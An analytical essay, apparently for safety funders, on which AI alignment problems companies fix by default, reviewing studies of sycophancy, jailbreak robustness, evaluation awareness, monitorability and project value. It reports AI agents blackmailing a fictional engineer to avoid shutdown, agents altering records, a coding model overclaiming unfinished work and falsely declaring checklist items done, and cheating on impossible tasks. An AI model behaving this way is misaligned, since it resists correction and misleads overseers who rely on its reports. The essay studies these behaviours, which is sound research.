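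A correlation across models also can't show what would have happened without safety work. The companies that train the most capable models tend to have the largest safety teams, so a high score may be partly due to those teams' work. But Ren and colleagues tested base models too, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with ability. Ability therefore seems to explain most of that result. Scores rose more steeply with ability among chat models, though, so the later training may have helped as well.

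Rankings also leave out the size of the improvement. If three successive models fail on 50%, 49% and 48% of attempts, their rankings on ability and safety have a correlation of 100%, but the problem has barely shrunk. A funder would also need to know how much the failure rate falls as ability increases, and how low it has to be before the problem stops mattering.

Finally, the 26 models were far weaker than those of 2026, and people could still judge most of their output. If a problem changes once people can no longer judge the output, a trend among weaker models is a poor guide to how stronger models will behave.

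A negative correlation doesn't prove neglect either. In 2024, companies seemed to be making sycophancy worse with each larger model. *Safetywashing* found almost the same correlation among base models, −65.6%, so chat training didn't seem to be the only cause. Anyone who projected that trend forward would have expected the models of 2026 to be very sycophantic.

### Successive generations since 2024

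*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on up to eight undesirable traits, including sycophancy towards people who claim authority. The newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. The paper notes that this result runs against the earlier finding that larger models are more sycophantic.

The 30 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only four pairs of models and a model that improves on one trait will often improve on related ones. All four newer models did better on most traits, which would happen by luck about one time in sixteen if we count each pair once. Results also varied a lot by company. Anthropic's oldest model was less sycophantic towards authority than the newest models from most other companies. If ability alone reduced sycophancy, an old model from one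 company shouldn't beat a new one from another, so the companies' training choices probably account for much of the difference.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios in which good behaviour had a downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to maintain its criticism. Many scenarios ran over several turns and increased the pressure if the model began to give in. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

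The study covers several successive models, and the newer one passed more often in each of these pairs:

| Older model | Pass rate | Newer model | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | GPT-5.2 | 87.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.1% | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.8% |

Petrova and Burden also found that the 37 behaviours they measured tended to rise and fall together. A single "general alignment factor" accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, much as one factor accounts for a good part of the variation in people's intelligence test scores. Models that resisted flattery were usually also better at protecting privacy and accepting correction. The exception was self-preservation, whose loading on the factor was −0.113, so close to zero that it looks more unrelated to the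 other behaviours than opposed to them.

The general factor correlated at 0.72 with a standard capability index across the 19 models that had both scores. Squaring this gives 0.52, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in general alignment. Deliberate effort could explain some of the rest. Mistral's Large 3 came last of the 24 models, just behind the company's smaller model, Small 3.2. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B came seventh, ahead of every other openly downloadable model and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

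If the factor reflects something real about how models learn, work on one fault could reduce others that nobody had thought to test, so ordinary development could deal with more than the visible problems. But Petrova and Burden warn that the pattern could also arise because companies train against many faults at once. They also had fewer models than behaviours, so the factor might look different with more models.

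The AI judge's scoring is reasonably good. When 50 people rated a selection of the conversations, their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's. Agreement was much lower on which particular faults a model had shown, which matters little for comparing overall scores but more for deciding which fault to work on.

In both studies, the companies themselves made the improvements. A researcher who had asked for a grant in 2024 to make chatbots slightly less sycophantic would probably have duplicated their work. That narrow problem shrank by default, although neither study shows that it would have shrunk without the companies' safety staff.

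### Resistance to attack

Robustness to attack has a much less encouraging record. It was the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models Petrova and Burden tested, including the three best. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model, scored 4.88 out of 5 for safety in general but only 4.03 for robustness.

Some newer models have done worse than the ones they replaced. Twenty-six professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Half of the prompts combined text with images. Human raters gave 82,256 ratings to the answers from two generations of four model families. The attacks succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-5, up from 19% against GPT-4o, and 19% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 9% against Claude Sonnet 3.5. The newer models from Mistral and Alibaba did slightly better than their predecessors, although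 Mistral's remained the easiest to attack.

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Customers dislike needless refusals, so the change may have made the models better products but easier to misuse. The panel of raters changed between the two rounds, from 17 people to 12, which could explain small differences but probably not a doubling.

Google's Gemma models got worse at resisting attacks and then better. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to evolve attacks against four generations of these models. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and does not claim statistical significance, but every run against Gemma 3 found more successful attacks than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

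Mitra then replayed the attacks that had evolved against one generation on the others, where only 1.4% to 7.9% of them worked. Someone who tried last year's successful attacks on this year's model would therefore see almost all of them fail, though a fresh search might still find plenty of new ones. Such low transfer is what one would expect if each generation fixes particular weaknesses, or simply has different ones, without becoming much harder to attack in general.

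A model's resistance to attacks can improve and then decline within a few months. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to matched attacks improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that the update to Fable 5.1 then lost most of the gain. Each model also had different weak points, with Opus 4.8 weakest on technical and operational requests and Fable 5.1 weakest on requests where persuasion helped. An attacking model found these failures in days, without guidance from a human expert.

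Companies put a lot of work into resisting misuse, so the problem isn't neglected. But the results don't look like steady progress towards a solution, and they support the earlier forecast of repeated patching. A project that blocks one more kind of jailbreak probably duplicates what companies will do after the next embarrassing report. It is less clear that ordinary development will produce a model that withstands new kinds of jailbreak.

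### How Anthropic trained away blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in its own models. It compares several fixes that raised the test score, though not all of them improved the model.

The test puts an AI agent in charge of tasks at an imaginary company. The agent has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the unethical behavior came mainly from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model worked as an agent, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from science fiction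 about how AIs behave.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved. Training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---:|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
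| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The improvement from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, because every training example showed an AI refusing almost the same temptation as in the test. Explaining the reasons for refusing helped much more. Training on advice to users worked just as well with a small fraction of the data, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the AI had nothing to gain.

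The models in the last two rows of the table have the same score on the original test, but the one trained to give advice did best in separate, broader audits. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Anthropic couldn't have told from the original test alone whether training had fixed only the symptom or something deeper.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outside researcher who tracked only the blackmail rate would have concluded one model too early that the problem was solved.

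Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Together they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

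Anthropic's safety researchers did this work after finding the fault in their own tests. No customer had complained about blackmail, since it happened only in invented scenarios. So the problem wasn't solved by default, if that means it would have gone away without safety work, and under commercial pressure alone the company might not have discovered it until agents were doing more important jobs. Still, an outside project with the same aim would largely have duplicated Anthropic's work.

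The improvement covers a particular family of tests. Anthropic later tested for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found leading models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. We can't tell from this whether misbehaviour as a whole went up or down, because a wider search will find more of it. But evidence that agents no longer blackmail people doesn't show that they no longer do harmful things to reach their goals.

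AI systems may soon do much of this kind of repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and tried to improve the model's scores without making it much less capable.

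The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Eight hours isn't long to invent a training method, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents could replace a research team. But starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

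Chen and colleagues did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it was also safety research. The faults they chose all had public benchmarks, and they contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. If the result holds up in companies' main models, the cost of reducing a measurable fault will fall sharply, and a funder should expect such faults to get attention even if they matter little to customers. Someone must still notice a fault and build a good measure of it before an agent can start reducing it.

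### What Greenblatt saw in everyday use

Benchmarks use tasks prepared in advance. The unfinished and oversold work that Greenblatt described in Redwood Research's April 2026 post occurred in long, difficult jobs. Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the models sound very well aligned, so Greenblatt hadn't expected this.

In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program so that its tasks could run side by side and stop when interrupted. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they covered had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

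Opus 4.5 typically admitted such omissions as soon as Greenblatt asked, but preventing them was harder. Greenblatt tried making the agent go through a checklist and declare every item complete before it could stop, but it sometimes made the declaration without completing the items. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were pursuing a secret plan. More likely, graders in training rewarded the appearance of success when work was hard to check.

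Opus 4.6 left jobs unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which grew from 200,000 tokens to a million. Opus 4.5 tended to give up as its context window filled up. If Greenblatt is right, this is a fairly clear case of an improvement by default. A longer context window makes a model more useful for all sorts of work, and here it also reduced a misleading behaviour, though it did little about the tendency behind it.

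Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, over half the time on some kinds of task. But Greenblatt had also started giving the models harder jobs around then, so the two models aren't directly comparable. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Greenblatt hadn't used, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly instructed not to. That rate was similar to earlier models', though Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic had been trying to reduce it.

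These observations can be consistent with improving test scores, because people give better models harder work. Suppose a model is honest about jobs that take a person an hour but often cheats on jobs that take a day, and its successor is honest about day-long jobs but cheats on week-long ones. A fixed test of day-long jobs would show the problem disappearing, while someone who always gives the model the hardest job it might manage would see no improvement.

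The fixed test is better for a company that wants to automate a particular task, but the moving test is more relevant to the rule of thumb, because the dangerous systems will be working at the limit of what AI can do. The models Greenblatt used are now several generations old. But OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its poor results for honest reporting, which suggests that the problem hadn't gone away five months later.

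### Models that suspect a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens that assumption. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

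If AISI ran 1,000 such cases, only about 40 would show how the model behaved without considering this. If it misbehaved in 5% of those 40, AISI would see two incidents, too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. The 40 cases might also be unusual in other ways, such as being especially short or simple.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. But evaluators can't tell from a low rate of misbehaviour whether a model is doing this or behaving well because it suspects a test. More realistic tests should help, although they take work to make. People rated the scenarios in Petrova and Burden's study 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, partly because some were deliberate attacks that ordinary users wouldn't attempt.

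Kutasov and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by experimenting on models whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so those models couldn't have learned about it. The models might still have inferred from the story that it was made up.

A developer could instead read a model's written reasoning to see why it behaved well, but this is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

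*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two examples from the companies' own tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because of this trend, Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes Jack Lindsey, has moved from aiming mainly at a complete understanding of neural networks towards methods that inspect a model's internal activity and could help within 6 to 18 months.

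Solving problems without writing out every step and recognising what kind of situation one is in are both useful abilities, so ordinary development can produce a model that is hard to test even if nobody wants one. Companies also have little commercial reason to weaken these abilities. By default, monitoring may therefore become less effective and evaluation awareness may increase, even while measurable behaviour improves.

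Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* seems to conflict with this, because training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did in its own. But Kutasov and colleagues had to compare many kinds of training to find one that generalized so well, and their most obvious attempt did not. Both accounts, which come from inside Anthropic, suggest that lasting fixes exist but that a company shouldn't assume it has found one just because its target score went up.

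### Whether alignment is improving fast enough

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Barak argues that this isn't enough, because people are also giving AI more important work. The graphs are "fake" because they sketch Barak's impressions rather than data.

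A model can do better than its predecessor on every test and still cause more damage. Suppose a model makes a serious unauthorised change in one of every 1,000 jobs, and the average damage is $100. The expected loss is 10 cents per job. Its successor makes such changes half as often, but companies now trust it with systems where the average damage is $1,000. The expected loss rises to 50 cents per job, five times as much.

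To keep the loss at 10 cents, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. So a falling failure rate is not by itself a good enough reason for a funder to stop working on a problem.

Barak lists resistance to attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved problems, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this list. Barak also thinks AI won't solve alignment while people wait, because the work needs many rounds of experiments and companies will keep giving AI more important jobs in the meantime. Chen and colleagues' agents can speed up some of those rounds, but only for faults that people already know how to measure.

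Barak is more hopeful about supervision. In early 2026 models had arguably passed the point where people could reliably supervise them at scale, yet their alignment was still improving. Barak thinks this is partly because developers could use some models to monitor others, which works as long as the models don't scheme or collude. Barak had not seen very significant signs of either, but warned that if models did start scheming, their awareness of their situation would make it hard to measure their alignment. AISI's results from December make it harder to check whether models have started scheming.

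## How to estimate whether a project duplicates work that would happen anyway

AI companies' own staff made most of the improvements that appear in tests of recent models, and an outside project with the same aims would mostly have repeated their work. Such duplication is easy to see afterwards, but someone choosing a project has to estimate it in advance. A rough calculation helps because the project most likely to succeed isn't always the one that adds the most to what would happen anyway.

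### The basic estimate

Let p be the probability that a project solves its problem in time, and q the probability that somebody else would solve it in time without the project. If the two are independent, the probability that the problem is solved in time only because of the project is p × (1 − q). Even when others would also have solved it in time, the project can add value by solving it earlier or better, which could mean fewer accidents in the meantime or more time to test the solution.

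For example, project A might try to make coding agents admit when they haven't finished a job, while project B looks for a way to supervise AI on work that nobody can check. A is much more likely to succeed, but companies have strong reasons to do it themselves.

| | Chance of success | Others succeed (slow takeoff) | Added value (slow) | Others succeed (fast takeoff) | Added value (fast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
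| Project A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Project B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

In a slow takeoff, B adds twice as much as A, even though B will probably fail. In a fast takeoff, A adds almost three times as much as B, because companies don't have time to do A's work themselves.

A funder who doesn't know which takeoff to expect can average the results for the two, weighted by probability. If f is the probability of a fast takeoff, A adds 0.08 + 0.48f and B adds 0.16 + 0.03f. These are equal when 0.45f = 0.08, or when f is about 18%. Above 18%, A is the better choice.

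The threshold is lower than the rule of thumb might suggest. Davidson put about a 25% chance on a takeoff shorter than a year. At 25%, A adds 0.20 and B about 0.17, so a funder who thinks a slow takeoff is three times as likely as a fast one should still choose A, the project that industry would probably have done. At 10%, A adds about 0.13 and B about 0.16. A project can add so much in the less likely takeoff that it adds more on average, so knowing which takeoff is more likely isn't enough to choose between projects.

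### What the example assumes

In the example, both problems are equally important and both projects cost the same. If B's problem mattered three times as much, B would add more than A in both a slow takeoff (0.48 to 0.08) and a fast one (0.57 to 0.56), so the probability of a fast takeoff would no longer affect the choice. If A instead cost half as much as B, the two would add the same amount per dollar in a slow takeoff.

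The calculation also assumes that a solution is worth the same in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and that each project is equally likely to succeed in both. The second assumption is optimistic because a project has less time in a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff halved both projects' chances of success, A would add 0.28 and B about 0.10, and the threshold would rise from 18% to about 30%. If a solution were instead worth twice as much in a fast takeoff, for example because fewer other safeguards would be ready, the threshold would fall to about 10%.

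The assumption that p and q are independent is more serious. A problem that is too hard for one team may be too hard for the others. Suppose there is a 25% chance that B's problem is solvable with current ideas. If it is, the project and the rest of the field each have an 80% chance of solving it, and if it isn't, nobody will. Each still has a 0.2 probability of success overall, as in the table. But the project now makes a difference only if the problem is solvable, the project succeeds and the others fail, and the probability of that is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. B adds a quarter of what it did before, which is less than A adds even in a slow takeoff, if A's figure stays the same.

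So the quantity to estimate is the chance that others fail *in the cases where the project succeeds*. This favours a project whose approach differs from everyone else's. If B could succeed only where the others fail, it would add its full 0.2. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* similarly suggests that funders make different bets from the companies.

Others may also solve the problem by a different method. Debate and amplification both aim to help people judge difficult work, so if one succeeds, the other may matter much less, even if nobody has worked on it. Robustness and alignment can't replace each other in this way, because an aligned system that attackers can easily manipulate is still dangerous.

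Finally, the table assumes that other people's plans don't depend on the project. A company that hears a foundation is paying for A may spend its own money on something else.

### The commercial equilibrium

According to an economic argument from September 2026, outsiders who do commercially useful safety work add roughly nothing, because companies reduce their own efforts in response. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company funds this work until the last dollar earns as much there as it would in capabilities research. When outsiders do part of the work for free, the next dollar of safety spending earns less, and the company moves money to capabilities until the returns are equal again.

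Suppose an extra dollar of capabilities research always earns a company $2, while an extra dollar of safety research earns 100/S dollars, where S is the total amount of useful safety work in millions of dollars a year. The company spends $50 million on safety, because at that point an extra dollar of safety research also earns $2. A foundation then pays for $5 million of work that is just as useful to the company. With $55 million of safety work, an extra dollar earns only about $1.82, so the company moves $5 million of its own safety budget to capabilities. Total safety work is $50 million again, and the foundation has in effect paid for $5 million of capabilities research.

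The argument also covers people inside companies who do work their employer wants for commercial reasons. It doesn't cover work that reduces existential risk but has little commercial value, since a company can't cut spending on work it was never going to fund.

The premise is plausible. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that companies adopt safety measures because of lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep good staff, and rarely for ethical reasons. Its precedent is cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry as breaches became expensive. These motives have probably become stronger since July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack.

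In the same illustration, if the attack made safety work 50% more valuable to the company, an extra dollar would earn 150/S, and the company would increase the total to $75 million without any help. A liability law could have a similar effect. This is why the argument favours policy work, along with technical projects too ambitious or too long-term for companies. The second half of the argument, about whether preventing visible failures makes governments less likely to act, concerns harm rather than duplication.

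Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to do much of the work that matters for existential risk, so duplication was a small concern. It matters more as those reasons grow. A project that a company could plausibly publish itself in two months is now a poor use of a safety grant.

### Why outside work can still add something

Companies may underinvest in safety because much of the benefit goes to their competitors. If one company's agent blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI agents altogether, and a rival can't easily prove that its own agent is safer because such failures are rare. Preventing the failure would have protected the rivals' sales too. When a chatbot lacks the ability to solve a problem, by contrast, the customer can try another and see at once whether it does better.

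*Safety and performance with competing managers* models this formally, assuming that any developer can cause a disaster that harms them all. Each developer's spending on safety benefits all of them equally, so each relies on the others, and they end up less safe than would be best for the group. For example, if a dollar of safety work is worth 40 cents to each of five companies, it is worth $2 to the industry, but no company will spend the dollar because it would get back only 40 cents.

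This shows that more safety work would be valuable, but it doesn't by itself show that outsiders can increase the total. A company that already spends too little on a problem may spend even less when a foundation helps. The reply is strongest when companies spend nothing, as in the example with five companies, because they have nothing to cut and each donated dollar adds a full dollar of work. Between these extremes, the amount a grant adds depends on how much of the funded work the companies would have done anyway. If they would have done 60% of a $5 million project, the grant adds about $2 million of work.

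Spillovers also vary by type of safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot refuses harmless requests and can switch to one that doesn't, so the company that fixes this gets most of the benefit. It gets much less of the benefit from preventing a rare disaster. Because a disaster at one company hurts the others, companies also have some reason to share what they learn about how to prevent disasters. A funder should therefore ask whether at least one company is likely to solve a problem and publish the solution, rather than whether every company will solve it.

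People who care about preventing catastrophe may also do the same work better. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail produced two models with equally good scores on the original test, but one did better in broader audits. A team that only wanted a good score would have had no reason to look for the difference. This is a reason to put motivated people on company safety teams even when the company would have hired somebody else. It is a weaker reason for outside projects, because the company's staff still decide which fix to use.

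In some cases, duplication is the purpose of a project. *Mapping Technical Safety Research* recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for safety evaluations regardless of how much work companies do on them, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this, since a firm that designs easier tests may get more business. If a company's evaluation and an independent one each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. The second evaluation adds much less if it copies the first one's methods and misses the same faults.

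Shah told Wiblin that outside research has changed how Google DeepMind assesses its safety measures, including one it had always planned to use. The equilibrium argument doesn't fit cases like this well, because it models safety work as an amount that a company can buy more or less of. An outsider who finds a better way to test a measure can make everything the company spends on that measure more effective. If a company's main constraint is how many changes its engineers can check, free research may replace a worse idea in the queue without reducing what the company spends on safety.

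The argument also applies more to some kinds of research than to others. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical work plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise, whereas empirical work makes less difference. This is a reasonable starting point, since empirical work is more often useful for current products. But the evaluations are empirical too, and a theoretical project can duplicate another theorist's work. "Roughly nothing" is a fair first guess at the difference made by a small improvement to something companies already sell. For other projects, a funder needs to find out what the companies are doing.

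### What companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

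The companies' safety research increasingly focused on aligning models before release and testing them. Their interest in bias had declined, and they published little on the safety of agents. Only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers, from companies and universities combined, dealt substantively with systems already in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. These made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. They credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors, and counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, although the universities had published only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall. The counts for factual and coding errors were much closer, at 24 for companies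 and 28 for universities. We would expect this smaller gap if companies follow commercial incentives, because customers notice these errors.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research* has the clearer breakdown of technical work on making advanced AI safe. It sorted its 80 papers into topics and used the companies' incentives to forecast which topics would get more attention.

| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast in 2024 |
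|---|---:|---:|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Continued effort |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Continued effort |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Continued effort |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Continued effort |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little change in incentives |
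| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Little change in incentives |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Little change in incentives |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. "Safety by design" means building AI in fundamentally different ways that might be easier to prove safe. "Controlling untrusted AI" means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code it writes.

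A low count doesn't mean that companies will leave a problem alone. None of the 80 papers was about control, but the forecast was that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. By August 2026, OpenAI had made monitoring compulsory for much of its research. Someone planning a basic monitoring project then would have badly underestimated q by relying on the 2024 count.

Sycophancy is a similar case. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only 6 company papers, over more than five years, that mentioned sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features or reward hacking in the title or abstract. But companies can train a model to stop flattering people without publishing a paper about it, and their newer models became less sycophantic soon after early 2025. A funder who read the paper count at that time could easily have concluded that companies weren't interested in sycophancy.

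High paper counts can also be misleading. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the topic's share could fall quickly if the company's priorities changed.

Companies also leave some research unpublished. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks can help attackers get round it, so companies probably do more robustness research than the table shows. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less research on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and suggest it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Other work is public but easy to miss. Google DeepMind had studied how AI systems cooperate, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research* left those papers out of its count because, for example, the first author was from another institution or the title lacked the right keywords.

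Even a real gap may not be a good opportunity, because outside researchers may lack the data to fill it. Companies have records of how people use their systems, while outside researchers mostly rely on public tests, old chat logs and reported incidents. A university project on whether chatbots make people dependent on them may therefore have a low q but also a low p. If both are 0.1, the project adds 0.09, about the same as A in a slow takeoff. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers secure access to these records, which would raise p for many such projects.

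### How much academics contribute

An older argument is that people who call AI safety neglected overlook academia. They count only researchers who say they work on preventing AI catastrophe, but many other academics work on robustness, explaining models' decisions or teaching robots what people want. Some of this work will help align powerful systems even if nobody intended it to.

The argument relies on multiplying a very large number of people by several small percentages. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, and 90% of their work is on capabilities. If 5% of that work also helps with the safety of current systems, and 10% of what helps carries over to much more powerful systems, then 0.45% of all academic AI work is relevant. If another 2% is directly about the safety of current systems, and 10% of that also carries over, that adds 0.2%. The total is 0.65%, or the equivalent of 585 people.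 Even if each of them contributes 80% less than a dedicated researcher, together they contribute the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers, which would have been a large addition to the field a few years ago.

None of these percentages is known, and the result is proportional to some of them. If only 1% of the work on current systems carries over, the equivalent of 117 researchers becomes about 12. Critics also replied that the core problems need people who focus on them, so the discount should be much larger than 80%. For example, someone might study robustness for years without asking whether a system would resist correction.

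This disagreement matters less for a particular project, because academics contribute much more to some problems than to others. Thousands of academics have reasons to make image recognition more reliable, so q is high for a project on that. Interpretability also suits universities, since much of it doesn't need the largest models and produces publishable results. Few academics will work out how to supervise a system much smarter than they are as a by-product of other research.

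The balance between universities and AI companies has also changed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the companies increasingly do the work of making models safe themselves. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the six universities. The older argument may well be right that people outside the dedicated safety community will do most of the work, but many of them will be at companies.

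### Checks to make before starting

The easiest check is to ask somebody on the relevant team. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah says that surprisingly few people do this before they work for months on research they want a company to use. He gets too much email to answer much of it, but he thinks most of the people who report to him would be fairly happy to discuss a proposal.

Asking why a company isn't working on a problem is important. A few years ago, outsiders published many jailbreaks and took them as evidence that companies couldn't align their models. Shah says that Google DeepMind hadn't even tried to stop jailbreaks, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to worry it much. By December 2025 its models were capable enough, and the company wanted research on defences. A funder who had asked only whether anyone was working on the problem would have learned that nobody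 was and inferred a low q, when it would have been more useful to ask what would make the company start.

A company's enthusiasm for a result is also ambiguous evidence. A team that badly wants the result is more likely to use it, but also more likely to produce it without help. Suppose that when the company is indifferent, a project has a 40% chance of success and others have an independent 50% chance of producing the same result. The project then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of getting the result. If the company is keen and those chances rise to 80% and 90%, the project adds only 8 points. So it helps to ask a keen team when it would do the work itself and what it would drop to make room.

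Product plans can help show whether a company will work on a problem anyway when its employees can't discuss unpublished research. If a company has announced agents that will work unsupervised for a week, it will soon have to deal with agents that lose track of their instructions. Its job advertisements may show that it has begun to build a team for this. Papers are useful too, but a search should cover the past few months and the specific problem, not just its broad category.

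The next step is to compare the proposed method with the simplest alternative. Shah says academic papers often use a poorly tuned baseline, an ordinary method that the researchers haven't put much effort into. The company would probably use that ordinary method anyway, so the project's added value is its improvement over it. If a new monitor catches 92% of bad actions and a carelessly built simple one catches 70%, the improvement looks like 22 percentage points. But if a week of tuning brings the simple one up to 90%, the new monitor adds only 2 points.

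The estimate of p should also include the chance that the company can use the result. Shah's team is most likely to adopt a solution or a measurement, and the easiest things to add are datasets, evaluations and monitors. He advises researchers to work out how much computing power a method needs, how much it slows answers and whether it makes the model worse at anything else. A method that both changes the software around a model and reads the model's internal activity is much harder to introduce because it involves several teams. This advice applies to research that a company should use now. A project that aims to understand a problem better may be worth doing even if no company would use it yet.

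The last check is to estimate how many months sooner the project would bring the solution. If others would certainly solve the problem eventually, the project prevents a disaster only if the deadline falls between its finishing date and theirs. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, spread evenly, is just under 3 percentage points a month. A project with an 80% chance of bringing a solution forward by three months in that year would therefore have about a 7% chance of making the difference. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is less than 1 point a month, so the same project would have about a 2% chance. The forecasts cover somewhat different events, but either gives a funder a better idea of the project's value than knowing only that somebody else would do it.

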